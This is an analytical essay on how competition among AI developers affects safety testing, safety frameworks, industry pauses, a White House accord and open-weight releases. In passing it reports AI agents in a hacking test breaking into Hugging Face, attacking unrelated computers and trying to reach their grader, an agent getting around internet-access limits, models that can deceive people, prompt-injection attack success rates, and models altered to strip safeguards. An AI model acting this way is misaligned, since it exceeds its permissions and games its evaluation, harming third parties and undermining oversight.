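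OpenAI's testing time shrank as its releases became more frequent. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers who had once had months to examine a model now sometimes had only days. One person who had six months to test GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released that April. METR, a non-profit that evaluated o3 before release, publicly noted that it had done so in a relatively short time.

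According to the Washington Post, OpenAI squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May 2024. OpenAI announced the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. The company told the newspaper that the launch had been stressful for staff but that it had not cut corners.

In 2025 OpenAI attributed the shorter tests to automation, which can replace much manual work. Many of its new models were also modest changes to earlier ones, so testers did not always have to start again. But outside testers have to learn how a new model behaves before they can find its weaknesses, so neither reason fully explains why they had so little time. Competition probably accounts for much of the change, though most of the people who told the newspaper this were anonymous.

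Google's delay in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker evidence of competitive pressure. Google released the model, then among the strongest available, on 25 March 2025, but did not publish the card, which describes the model's tests and limits, until mid-April. Independent researchers complained that the card contained little about dangerous capabilities. Google had signed international commitments in Seoul in May 2024 that included being open about its safety work.

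Google said that the release was experimental, that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available, and that it had tested the model before release. If it had, the delay saved very little time, and the people who write and approve such documents may simply not have kept up with the release. Competition helps to explain why Google called a model that anyone could use "experimental", but the late card alone does not show that Google tested less.

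### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some developers account for competition in their safety frameworks, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards those capabilities require. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed. It also had to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

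The argument for such a clause is quite good. If anyone can already use a rival's dangerous model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect few people and may send customers to the less careful company. But OpenAI itself decides whether the clause applies, and its sales are at stake. If several firms adopt similar clauses, one careless release would allow all of them to lower their standards, which is how safety falls step by step in the race model. The clause shows the influence of competition more clearly than the reported cuts in testing, whose motives are uncertain, because it explicitly refers to rivals. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios.

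In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. This is close to the result of the race model, in which a leader can take safety precautions only in proportion to its lead.

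Competition is clearly part of the explanation, but Anthropic can also argue that a lone pause does little good, because the most capable models would then come from companies less willing to stop. Amodei makes a version of this argument about countries in his second essay, where he calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. His position is weakened by the fact that every competitor can reason the same way, and the promise to pause was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it was difficult.

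Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had also promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the next international summit, and all four did so in February 2025. The table compares those versions, some of which the firms have since revised.

| Firm | Main dangers covered | What the firm does if safeguards fall short | How other developers' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Pauses development and deployment | Microsoft compares the model's dangers with what available tools already allow |
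| Google | The same weapons and cyberattacks, automated AI research, deception by the model | Withholds general release until a governance body approves the safety case | Google may make its own adoption of some measures depend on other developers adopting them |
| Amazon | The same weapons and cyberattacks, automated AI research | Does not deploy the model | No explicit condition |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Stops development at the critical level and withholds release at the high level | Meta asks whether its model would uniquely enable an attack |

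Google's condition is the closest to OpenAI's. Google reasons that some precautions have little social value unless every developer takes them. Security against theft, for example, has little social value if thieves can steal an equally capable model elsewhere. Microsoft's and Meta's comparisons also let rivals affect the outcome, though less openly. When a competitor releases a model with a dangerous ability, a new model with the same ability adds less danger, so it may get a lower risk rating even if its developer has done nothing to make it safer.

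Microsoft's and Meta's promises to stop development are the strongest as written. Amazon's rule is narrower because it covers only deployment, so Amazon could keep training a dangerous model and using it in research. None of the four firms had publicly stopped developing a model under these 2025 rules when it published them, and a rule that has never made a firm give anything up is weak evidence of what the firm would do under pressure.

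### Pauses after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that they attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to reach the program grading them. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, on models it was preparing for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, also halted outside tests of their hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

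OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access, and later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Zuckerberg said Meta had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he saw no need for the whole industry to slow down.

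These decisions are the best evidence against the idea that competition always wins. OpenAI gave up training time and a release at the height of its contest with Anthropic. But other things made the pauses easier or more urgent than a planned delay would have been:

- The July attack was public and damaged another company. OpenAI had a strong reason to show that it could control its agents.
- Former researchers had issued warnings that spread widely, and some employees had resigned, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A firm that ignored its staff risked losing more of them.
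- OpenAI was short of computing power. Demand for its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was so high that in September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, and pausing some training may have freed chips for existing customers.
- Anthropic was also slowing some of its work, so OpenAI's lead over its closest rival was less at risk.

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He pointed out that the developers had made no formal agreement, so any of them could speed up again without warning.

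The pauses were short, too. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, it had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November, about two months after the report that it had shelved 6.1. If the newer models are safer, a working safety process should produce a delay of that length. The delay also fits the race model, because a firm near the front can pause for a few weeks without losing its place. The pauses followed accidents, so they are weak evidence of whether a firm would stop before one.

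### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of the leading developers described the pressure in much the same terms as the race model. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures, each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, ask the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

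Their employers soon made similar arguments. On 9 September OpenAI called for someone to slow the race, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, put it. Sam Altman also discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting, though Siddiqui reports that agreement would be difficult to reach. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

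- Outside evaluators would work inside each developer with access similar to an employee's, and check whether it was following its own rules.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can act on their own and deceive people, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for others.

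The heads of the four largest developers endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Sam Altman also agreed to admit evaluators, and accepted that OpenAI would have to give something up to put more weight on safety (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new abilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). That would protect the public from misuse of the newest models, but companies would still race to develop them internally.

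#### Whether the firms mean it

The leading firms have commercial reasons to ask for a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote. In the race model, if every team stopped at once, the leader would keep its lead. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, he argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, while start-ups and companies that make many small models cannot. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially downloadable ones.

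Sacks's objection applies well to audits with a fixed price but less well to a limit on the most advanced models, which no start-up in his example is building. Anthropic has also already slowed its own work. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, for its next flagship by at least six weeks, to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, and over 100 more employees were to follow. Amodei attributed the delay to a need for better safeguards and said no incident had caused it.

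That makes Anthropic's delay a better test of voluntary caution than OpenAI's pauses. The delay was still a small sacrifice for a company that had raised $81.3 billion in its share sale eleven days earlier, and smaller experiments continued. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not.

#### What stands in the way of an agreement

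Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on limiting what they produce, so Amodei's plan would need a government exemption. Firms would also have to trust each other to keep the agreement, and Amodei hopes resident evaluators would check that they do. The New Indian Express compares his proposed speed limit with the nuclear arms treaties he cites as a model, which worked partly because satellites could be used to count missiles. But from outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where a model is answering users' questions.

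In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI proposes perplexity as a measure that outsiders could compare. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower figure generally means a more capable model. OpenAI has begun publishing how its perplexity has improved, and it wants developers to prove that their safeguards work before they pass agreed levels. *Racing to the Precipice* implies that this could be dangerous, because firms take more risks when they know exactly how close their rivals are. But the paper also notes that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Publishing the figures is probably worthwhile if an agreement follows, but it may make the race worse otherwise.

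China complicates the plan further. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The New Indian Express describes what appears to be the paper's model, in which two competitors face one of four situations: both pause; both race; both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat; or the leader pauses while the other accelerates to catch up.

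The newspaper places Amodei's plan in the last situation because he wants to slow American development while using export controls on chips to hold China back. In the model, that situation ends when the trailing competitor becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, which restricting its chips does not achieve. The newspaper therefore thinks Amodei should have written more in his essay about sharing information on accidents with China. That criticism is fair if Chinese leaders underestimate the risk, but weaker if they already understand it and expect to win anyway, in which case limiting their chips at least slows them down.

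In September, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" the same month. Trump's answer implies that the prize is so large that losing it would be a disaster, which corresponds to a value of e close to 1.

By the end of November, the firms were asking for laws. Amodei's second essay proposes risk assessments, independent testing, resident evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government power over the pace of the most advanced models. Ya Libnan reports that the speed limit would include a 60- to 90-day pause before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. Mustafa Suleyman said that Microsoft saw no way forward without regulation, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory,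 backed a British call for a global agreement to keep AI under human control.

### The White House accord

The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government review their most advanced models before release. Fortune (2026) reports that he had cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he feared that an earlier version would get in the way of America's lead over China. Like the companies, the government worried that caution would help a rival.

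Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do during training and use, give an internal team the power to check its controls, have an outside auditor or evaluator examine them, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

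Outside auditors could discover shortcuts that a company would otherwise hide, and a board committee would find it harder to claim ignorance after an accident. But the accord does not limit how fast anyone may develop models. It also creates no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If each company hires its own auditor and agrees on tests with it, competitors cannot easily compare their approvals, and a company that wants a quick release has a reason to choose a lenient auditor. The signatories have promised to develop shared standards, which would reduce that problem.

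Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Amazon was two months away from releasing Ergo. Their own frameworks still apply, and Microsoft's 2025 promise to pause development went further than anything in the accord.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the six signatories met on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have held their first board reviews. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The accord creates no legal duties, so a company that misses these dates faces no penalty under it. By early December, Congress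 had not passed any of the rules the developers had asked for.

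## What open release changes for safety

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could stop them because they ran on machines it controlled. It could also pause training and keep GPT-6.1 Astra from the public. A developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, so open release directly affects safety. This effect is certain, though its size varies a great deal between models. Open release may also affect safety indirectly, if strong free models push developers of closed models to release sooner, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

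### What a developer cannot take back

In one month, Hugging Face counted 136,783 downloads of a compressed version of Muse Glimmer, the small model Meta released in August 2026. The downloaded copies would keep working even if Meta deleted the page. If someone later found that the model was unusually good at something dangerous, Meta could do little beyond warning people.

Even small corrections to an open model are hard to deliver. In the model card for *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, a compressed version of the model, Meta explains that its earlier files had a faulty template, the text that frames each request. The fault could give the model two conflicting settings for how long to reason. Meta fixed the files and asked people who had the old ones to download them again. If Meta had been hosting the model, it could have made the change once for everyone.

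Weaknesses in the model itself are harder to fix. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads either one may follow them. In a test Meta reports, such attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against Glimmer, 25.6% against Google's Gemma 4 and 40.3% against Alibaba's Qwen3.6. If Meta finds a better defence, people who run Glimmer will have to install a new version to get it. Meta advises them to add their own protections, which shifts the work to people who often know far less about the model.

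The developer also cannot see how people use their copies or stop them from removing the safeguards. In their 2025 opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models altered in this way, hundreds of them made from gpt-oss.

A developer that keeps its weights private has a good chance of controlling the model, but weights can leak, as Stable Diffusion's did. The permanence of an open release also benefits honest users. A company that runs its own copy of Llama can keep using it indefinitely, whereas Verint had to rebuild part of its product when Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku.

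### Whether free models hurry the closed ones

The argument for an indirect effect is that a strong free model shrinks the lead of closed models and forces their prices down. Their developers then earn less from each model, and for a shorter time, so they have a reason to release the next one sooner and test it less. In the race model, too, a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

The early steps have reasonable support. By July 2026 Z.ai's free GLM-5.2 had tied with Meta's paid Muse Spark 1.1. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 the same month undermined investors' confidence in the American lead and raised questions about billions of dollars of spending on data centres. Prices also fell steeply during 2026, although free models were only one cause.

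There is much less evidence that closed developers then released sooner. The most direct comes from January 2025, when Sam Altman responded to DeepSeek's R1 by writing that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched o3-mini four days later, but Altman had already said in December that he was aiming for the end of January. Although his remark is good evidence that he felt pressure, it does little to show that the pressure changed OpenAI's schedule.

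Meta's releases in 2026 fit the argument better. It launched Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, version 1.2 on 5 August and version 1.3 on 2 September, while free models were matching it. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also selling better models at the time, which would have been reason enough to hurry. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work within weeks of Kimi K3's release, which is evidence against a strong effect.

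How much free models pressure a firm to shorten its testing probably depends on who its nearest competitor is. OpenAI's closest rival is Anthropic, so a free model that trails both by several months does not determine how long either can spend on testing. Meta was much closer to the best free models and had more to fear from them. If this is right, free models put the most pressure on firms just ahead of them and the least on the firms with the most dangerous models.

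A simple calculation shows what is at stake for the seller. Suppose a closed model earns its profit only until a free model matches it, L months after the closed model is ready, and that the developer spends d extra months on testing. The share of the profit it loses is

d / L.

If a seller expects four months of sales before a free model arrives, an extra month of testing costs a quarter of the profit, and if it expects twelve months, a twelfth. This assumes that the free model arrives on a fixed date. If its developer needs to distil the closed model first, it cannot start until the closed model is on sale, so a month of testing also delays the free model by a month and costs the seller much less. Anthropic's complaints about distillation suggest that some developers do depend on it, but nobody has measured how much.

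### How much a release adds

Nearly every capable model could help somebody do harm, so the useful comparison is between a world with the release and a world without it. The difference is the marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it.

Some risk always exists without a new model, because a person with bad intentions can already use search engines, textbooks, closed models and earlier open-weight ones. A new model that explains something no better than a library book adds little risk. Most disagreements about marginal risk are about which of these alternatives a developer should compare its model with.

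| Compared with | A release looks safe if | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and books | The same facts are easy to find | A model can also explain, plan and correct mistakes |
| Closed models | A closed model is at least as capable | The closed model's developer can refuse requests and ban users |
| Other open-weight models | A free model is at least as capable | Each release makes the next one look safer |

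A firm deciding whether to publish a model would most naturally compare it with other open-weight models, but this comparison has a serious flaw because it ignores the cumulative effect of successive releases. Suppose six developers publish models in turn, and each model lets a misuser achieve 10% more than the best free model before it. Each developer can honestly call its own contribution small, but by the sixth release a misuser can achieve 77% more than at the start (1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77).

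A developer can argue that its release only brought the danger forward by two months, because a rival would have published something similar by then. That may be true, and it is a fair reason to think one firm's restraint achieves little. But the same reasoning underlies the clauses that let firms relax their safety frameworks when competitors do, and in both cases it fails if every firm relies on it.

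One remedy is to measure each model against a fixed standard as well as against its rivals. Özcan and colleagues want common standards with clear thresholds for open release. Fixed thresholds would stop the gradual drift, but they would bind only the developers that accept them. A firm that held back a model after a rival had released one past the threshold would protect few people.

#### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

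OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more safety testing. Altman said the company could not pull the weights back once they were out. In this case, the irreversibility of open release made OpenAI more careful, even though it was competing with free Chinese models.

OpenAI took the unusual step of testing gpt-oss as a misuser might, training copies of it under controlled conditions to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. OpenAI reported that the altered copies still did worse than o3, a closed model it had rated below its high-risk level. Compared with other open-weight models, they might have added slightly to what people could do in biology. OpenAI concluded that the danger was not "substantially" greater than that of existing models, and published the weights in August.

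This was a good test in one respect, because a developer that measures only the safety-trained version of an open-weight model learns little about the version a misuser would have. The comparison with o3 was also useful. Equal ability would not have meant equal risk, because OpenAI could monitor o3 but not gpt-oss. But o3 was itself below the high-risk level, so the result also placed gpt-oss below a standard that did not depend on rival models.

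Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the release of gpt-oss by its own rules, against a changing standard and without outside oversight. Outside experts did review the method, but OpenAI alone made the decision. The test also showed only what OpenAI's staff could get the model to do in 2025. People will have gpt-oss for years, and may find better ways to train it or connect it to stronger tools.

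Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without reporting comparable tests. OpenAI's testing therefore did little to limit what people could download, though it showed other developers how to run such tests.

#### Meta's assessment of Muse Glimmer

Meta did much less testing on Glimmer. This was partly justified, because Meta's framework requires a full assessment only for "Frontier AI", and Glimmer is generally less capable than the larger Muse Spark it came from. Meta still assessed Glimmer as a precaution and rated its risk "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of control, in which a model escapes human supervision.

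Meta inferred two of Glimmer's three ratings, those for hacking and loss of control, from Muse Spark 1.0, which had been rated "moderate or lower" on both. Glimmer is broadly weaker, so Meta gave it the same ratings. That is reasonable for a model that is weaker across the board, but Glimmer's training focused on working as an agent, which uses skills that are also useful for hacking. Testing Glimmer directly would have taken little effort compared with the harm a wrong rating could cause, since nobody can recall the model.

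The same shortcut would not have worked for chemical and biological weapons, because Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* concluded that the larger model probably reached the high-risk level in that area before safeguards. Meta therefore tested Glimmer directly and compared it with open-weight models that were already available. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the six tests.

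| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 (31B) | Qwen3.6 (27B) | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Hazardous chemistry (WMDP) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
| Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

Kimi K3 beat Glimmer on all six tests, which Meta took as a sign that Glimmer was unlikely to make new threats possible. Gemma is a better comparison because it is about the same size as Glimmer and was already free. Kimi needs expensive servers, whereas Glimmer runs on a personal computer, where no hosting company can notice misuse. Gemma beat Glimmer on four of the six tests, which also supports Meta's conclusion. However, OpenAI trained gpt-oss for harmful tasks, and Glimmer's model card describes no similar attempt.

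Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October and based on Muse Spark 1.2, is a harder case. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) had found that the previous version was high-risk before safeguards, though not for loss of control, and that several layers of safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Some of these layers, such as request filters and user bans, work only while somebody hosts the model. Meta gave the open version extra safety training to make it harder to misuse on its own, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open*. Training is the only safeguard that stays with the weights, but users can alter it. The best argument for releasing the model is that stronger free models already existed for coding, including Kimi K3, which clearly beat it.

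### What a few months' lag is worth

Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the overall gap at about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks.

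A lag gives people time to prepare for an ability before anyone can download a model that has it. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding weaknesses in software, and strictly limited access to it. If the institute's range applies to Mythos, a downloadable model of similar skill would have appeared between August and November. Until then, people with access to Mythos could look for the weaknesses that such a model would also find, and repair them. Limiting access may have lengthened the lag, because other developers could not easily distil a model they could not use.

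The value of those four months depends on how quickly people can build a defence. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but a hospital with old computers may take a year to install the fix. New vaccines and better checks on who orders genetic material take even longer. Four months is useful against many cyberattacks but nearly useless against a new biological weapon, unless people start preparing well before any model can help make one.

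The lag between open-weight and closed models is an average across many tests. An open-weight model can be a year behind at one task and equal at another, and a developer may discover a dangerous ability only after release. The lag also doesn't measure safeguards, so a closed model that refuses to help with an attack may be less useful to an attacker than an open one four months behind it.

The lag may not last, because it depends on how fast both groups of developers work. If the leading American laboratories stopped for six months and the publishers of open-weight models carried on, the open models could overtake the closed ones, and nobody could then withdraw the strongest model in the world. This is a serious problem for any plan to slow only closed developers. The problem is smaller if open-weight progress relies heavily on copying closed models, because the copying would slow down too.

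### The July 2026 letter

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups argued for openness in an open letter to the US government on 24 July 2026. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists IBM, Dell, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator among the letter's first signatories. They asked officials not to impose early restrictions on open models, to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and to distinguish in law between ordinary distillation and unlawful copying of closed models.

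The signatories accept that open weights have "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the models they release and altered versions are hard to trace. They argue that a ban would make these risks worse, mainly citing the benefits of openness for defenders, researchers and the balance of power.

#### Defenders

The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. This is persuasive for organisations that cannot send their code or network records to an outside company. If they run an open model themselves, its developer also cannot cut off their access in the middle of an attack. Open models offer less benefit to organisations that are willing to use closed ones, which are usually better and which developers can offer to defenders first.

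Defenders are also at a disadvantage because they must fix every serious weakness, while an attacker needs only one. But defenders know their own systems better and can repair them permanently. Whether a free model helps attackers more than defenders probably depends on how quickly organisations install repairs, and no large study has settled the question.

#### Research

Outside researchers who have a model's weights can examine what happens inside it, change it and repeat each other's experiments. Through an API, they see only its outputs, and the developer can change the model without telling them. Academics did more public work on language models after Meta released LLaMA, which is some evidence that researchers make good use of access to weights.

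The letter goes further and claims that open-source software proved openness can be safer than secrecy. The comparison is weak for models, because nobody can find a fault by reading weights as a programmer can by reading source code, and corrections to the original do not reach derivatives people have already made. Researchers can still usefully discover that a model behaves badly, but fixing it for everyone is much harder than with software.

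Most of this research also does not need the newest model. A developer could publish a model after it has fallen behind, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2, or lend the weights of its best model to selected laboratories. Either would give researchers much of what they want at lower risk, but a developer that lends weights would choose who gets them and might exclude critics.

#### Power

The signatories also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because a breach, a fault or a bad decision at one company could affect everyone who depends on it. The attack on Hugging Face, which signed the letter, partly supports their case, since closed models carried it out before their developer had released them and restrictions on open weights would not have prevented it.

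Open weights spread power among users more than among developers. Anyone may run Kimi K3, but only a company with enormous resources can train its successor. Even so, millions of copies would make it far harder for a government or company to deny people AI altogether. Someone who fears that kind of control more than a catastrophe caused by a few people has good reason to accept more risk from misuse.

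#### The firms that did not sign

Constantin (2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*) pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the signatories and would gain most from a crackdown on open models. Amazon was not among the first signatories either. It is hard to draw conclusions from the companies' motives, because signatories such as Nvidia, Dell and Microsoft earn money when people run open models, and OpenAI and Google publish some themselves.

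Anthropic declined to sign, the Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *開放權重AI模型 再成華府焦點*, citing Reuters. Dario Amodei believes increasingly capable open-weight models could help people develop biological weapons from public information. In a statement, he said that sufficiently capable tools could use publicly available materials to spread infectious disease.

Amodei's concern exposes the main gap in the letter, which discusses defence against hackers but not biology. Defenders cannot repair human bodies overnight, and a single person with a dangerous model could harm people everywhere. The argument is strongest for models far more capable than Glimmer or gpt-oss, neither of which came close to that level in its developer's tests. The Straits Times reports that Amodei wants mandatory government safety reviews for both open and closed models. This is milder than the ban the letter opposes, and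 Anthropic's own models would have to pass the same reviews.

### How governments treat open weights

The White House sided with the signatories within two weeks. On 4 August, Trump's advisers told developers that the voluntary tests he had ordered in June, which mainly measure hacking ability, would not cover open-weight models, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*.

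Other accounts of the meeting describe the exemption differently. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, wrote that it covers open models made by American companies, while The Straits Times applied it to Chinese ones. The headline of Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, does not limit it to either country. The accounts are consistent if officials exempted all open-weight models, but outsiders cannot check this because, according to Hess, the White House had no plans to publish the rules.

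Exempting open-weight models seems backwards for safety, because testers who find a problem in a closed model after release can ask the developer to fix it, but with an open-weight model they can only warn people. The exemption is easier to defend if open-weight models keep lagging behind closed ones, because officials will usually have tested a closed model with the same hacking ability several months earlier. Officials can also download and test any open-weight model without permission, though by then it is too late to stop the release. Chinese developers would have had little reason to give the US government their models before release, so a programme that included open weights might in practice have slowed only American ones.

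That worry about China shaped both sides of the debate. Five Democratic senators wrote to Trump on the day of the meeting, asking for a law to make testing of the most advanced American models permanent. They also warned against opaque restrictions on American systems at a time when Chinese ones looked cheaper and easier to get. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open models and that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours.

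Later measures have not closed the gap. The White House accord of September commits Meta and Nvidia to monitor what their models can do in use, but they can do this only for models they host, not for copies on other people's computers. In November a congressional commission proposed limiting the use of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive systems, which would still leave developers free to publish them. Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November. UDN reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance had personally pressed for his return, partly because they regard him as a champion of American open-weight models. A policy chief at Y Combinator said that any political resistance to Huang could be an early sign of a crackdown on those models.

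The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of genuinely open-source models from preparing some of the technical documents that other developers must supply. If a model poses a "systemic risk", however, all the duties apply whatever its licence, as Kitson explains. The Act presumes such a risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it requires developers of these models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand an assessment before release and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

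Muse Glimmer probably qualifies for the exemption because it has an Apache licence and is modest in size. Muse Spark Open probably does not, because its licence restricts use, and a model of its size may well exceed the computing threshold anyway. The European rule fits the direct effect of open release better than the American one, since its requirements for developers increase as the model becomes more dangerous. But computing power is only a rough measure of danger, and developers can report only the incidents they hear about. Meta has also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, so it will have to show its compliance with the law in another way.
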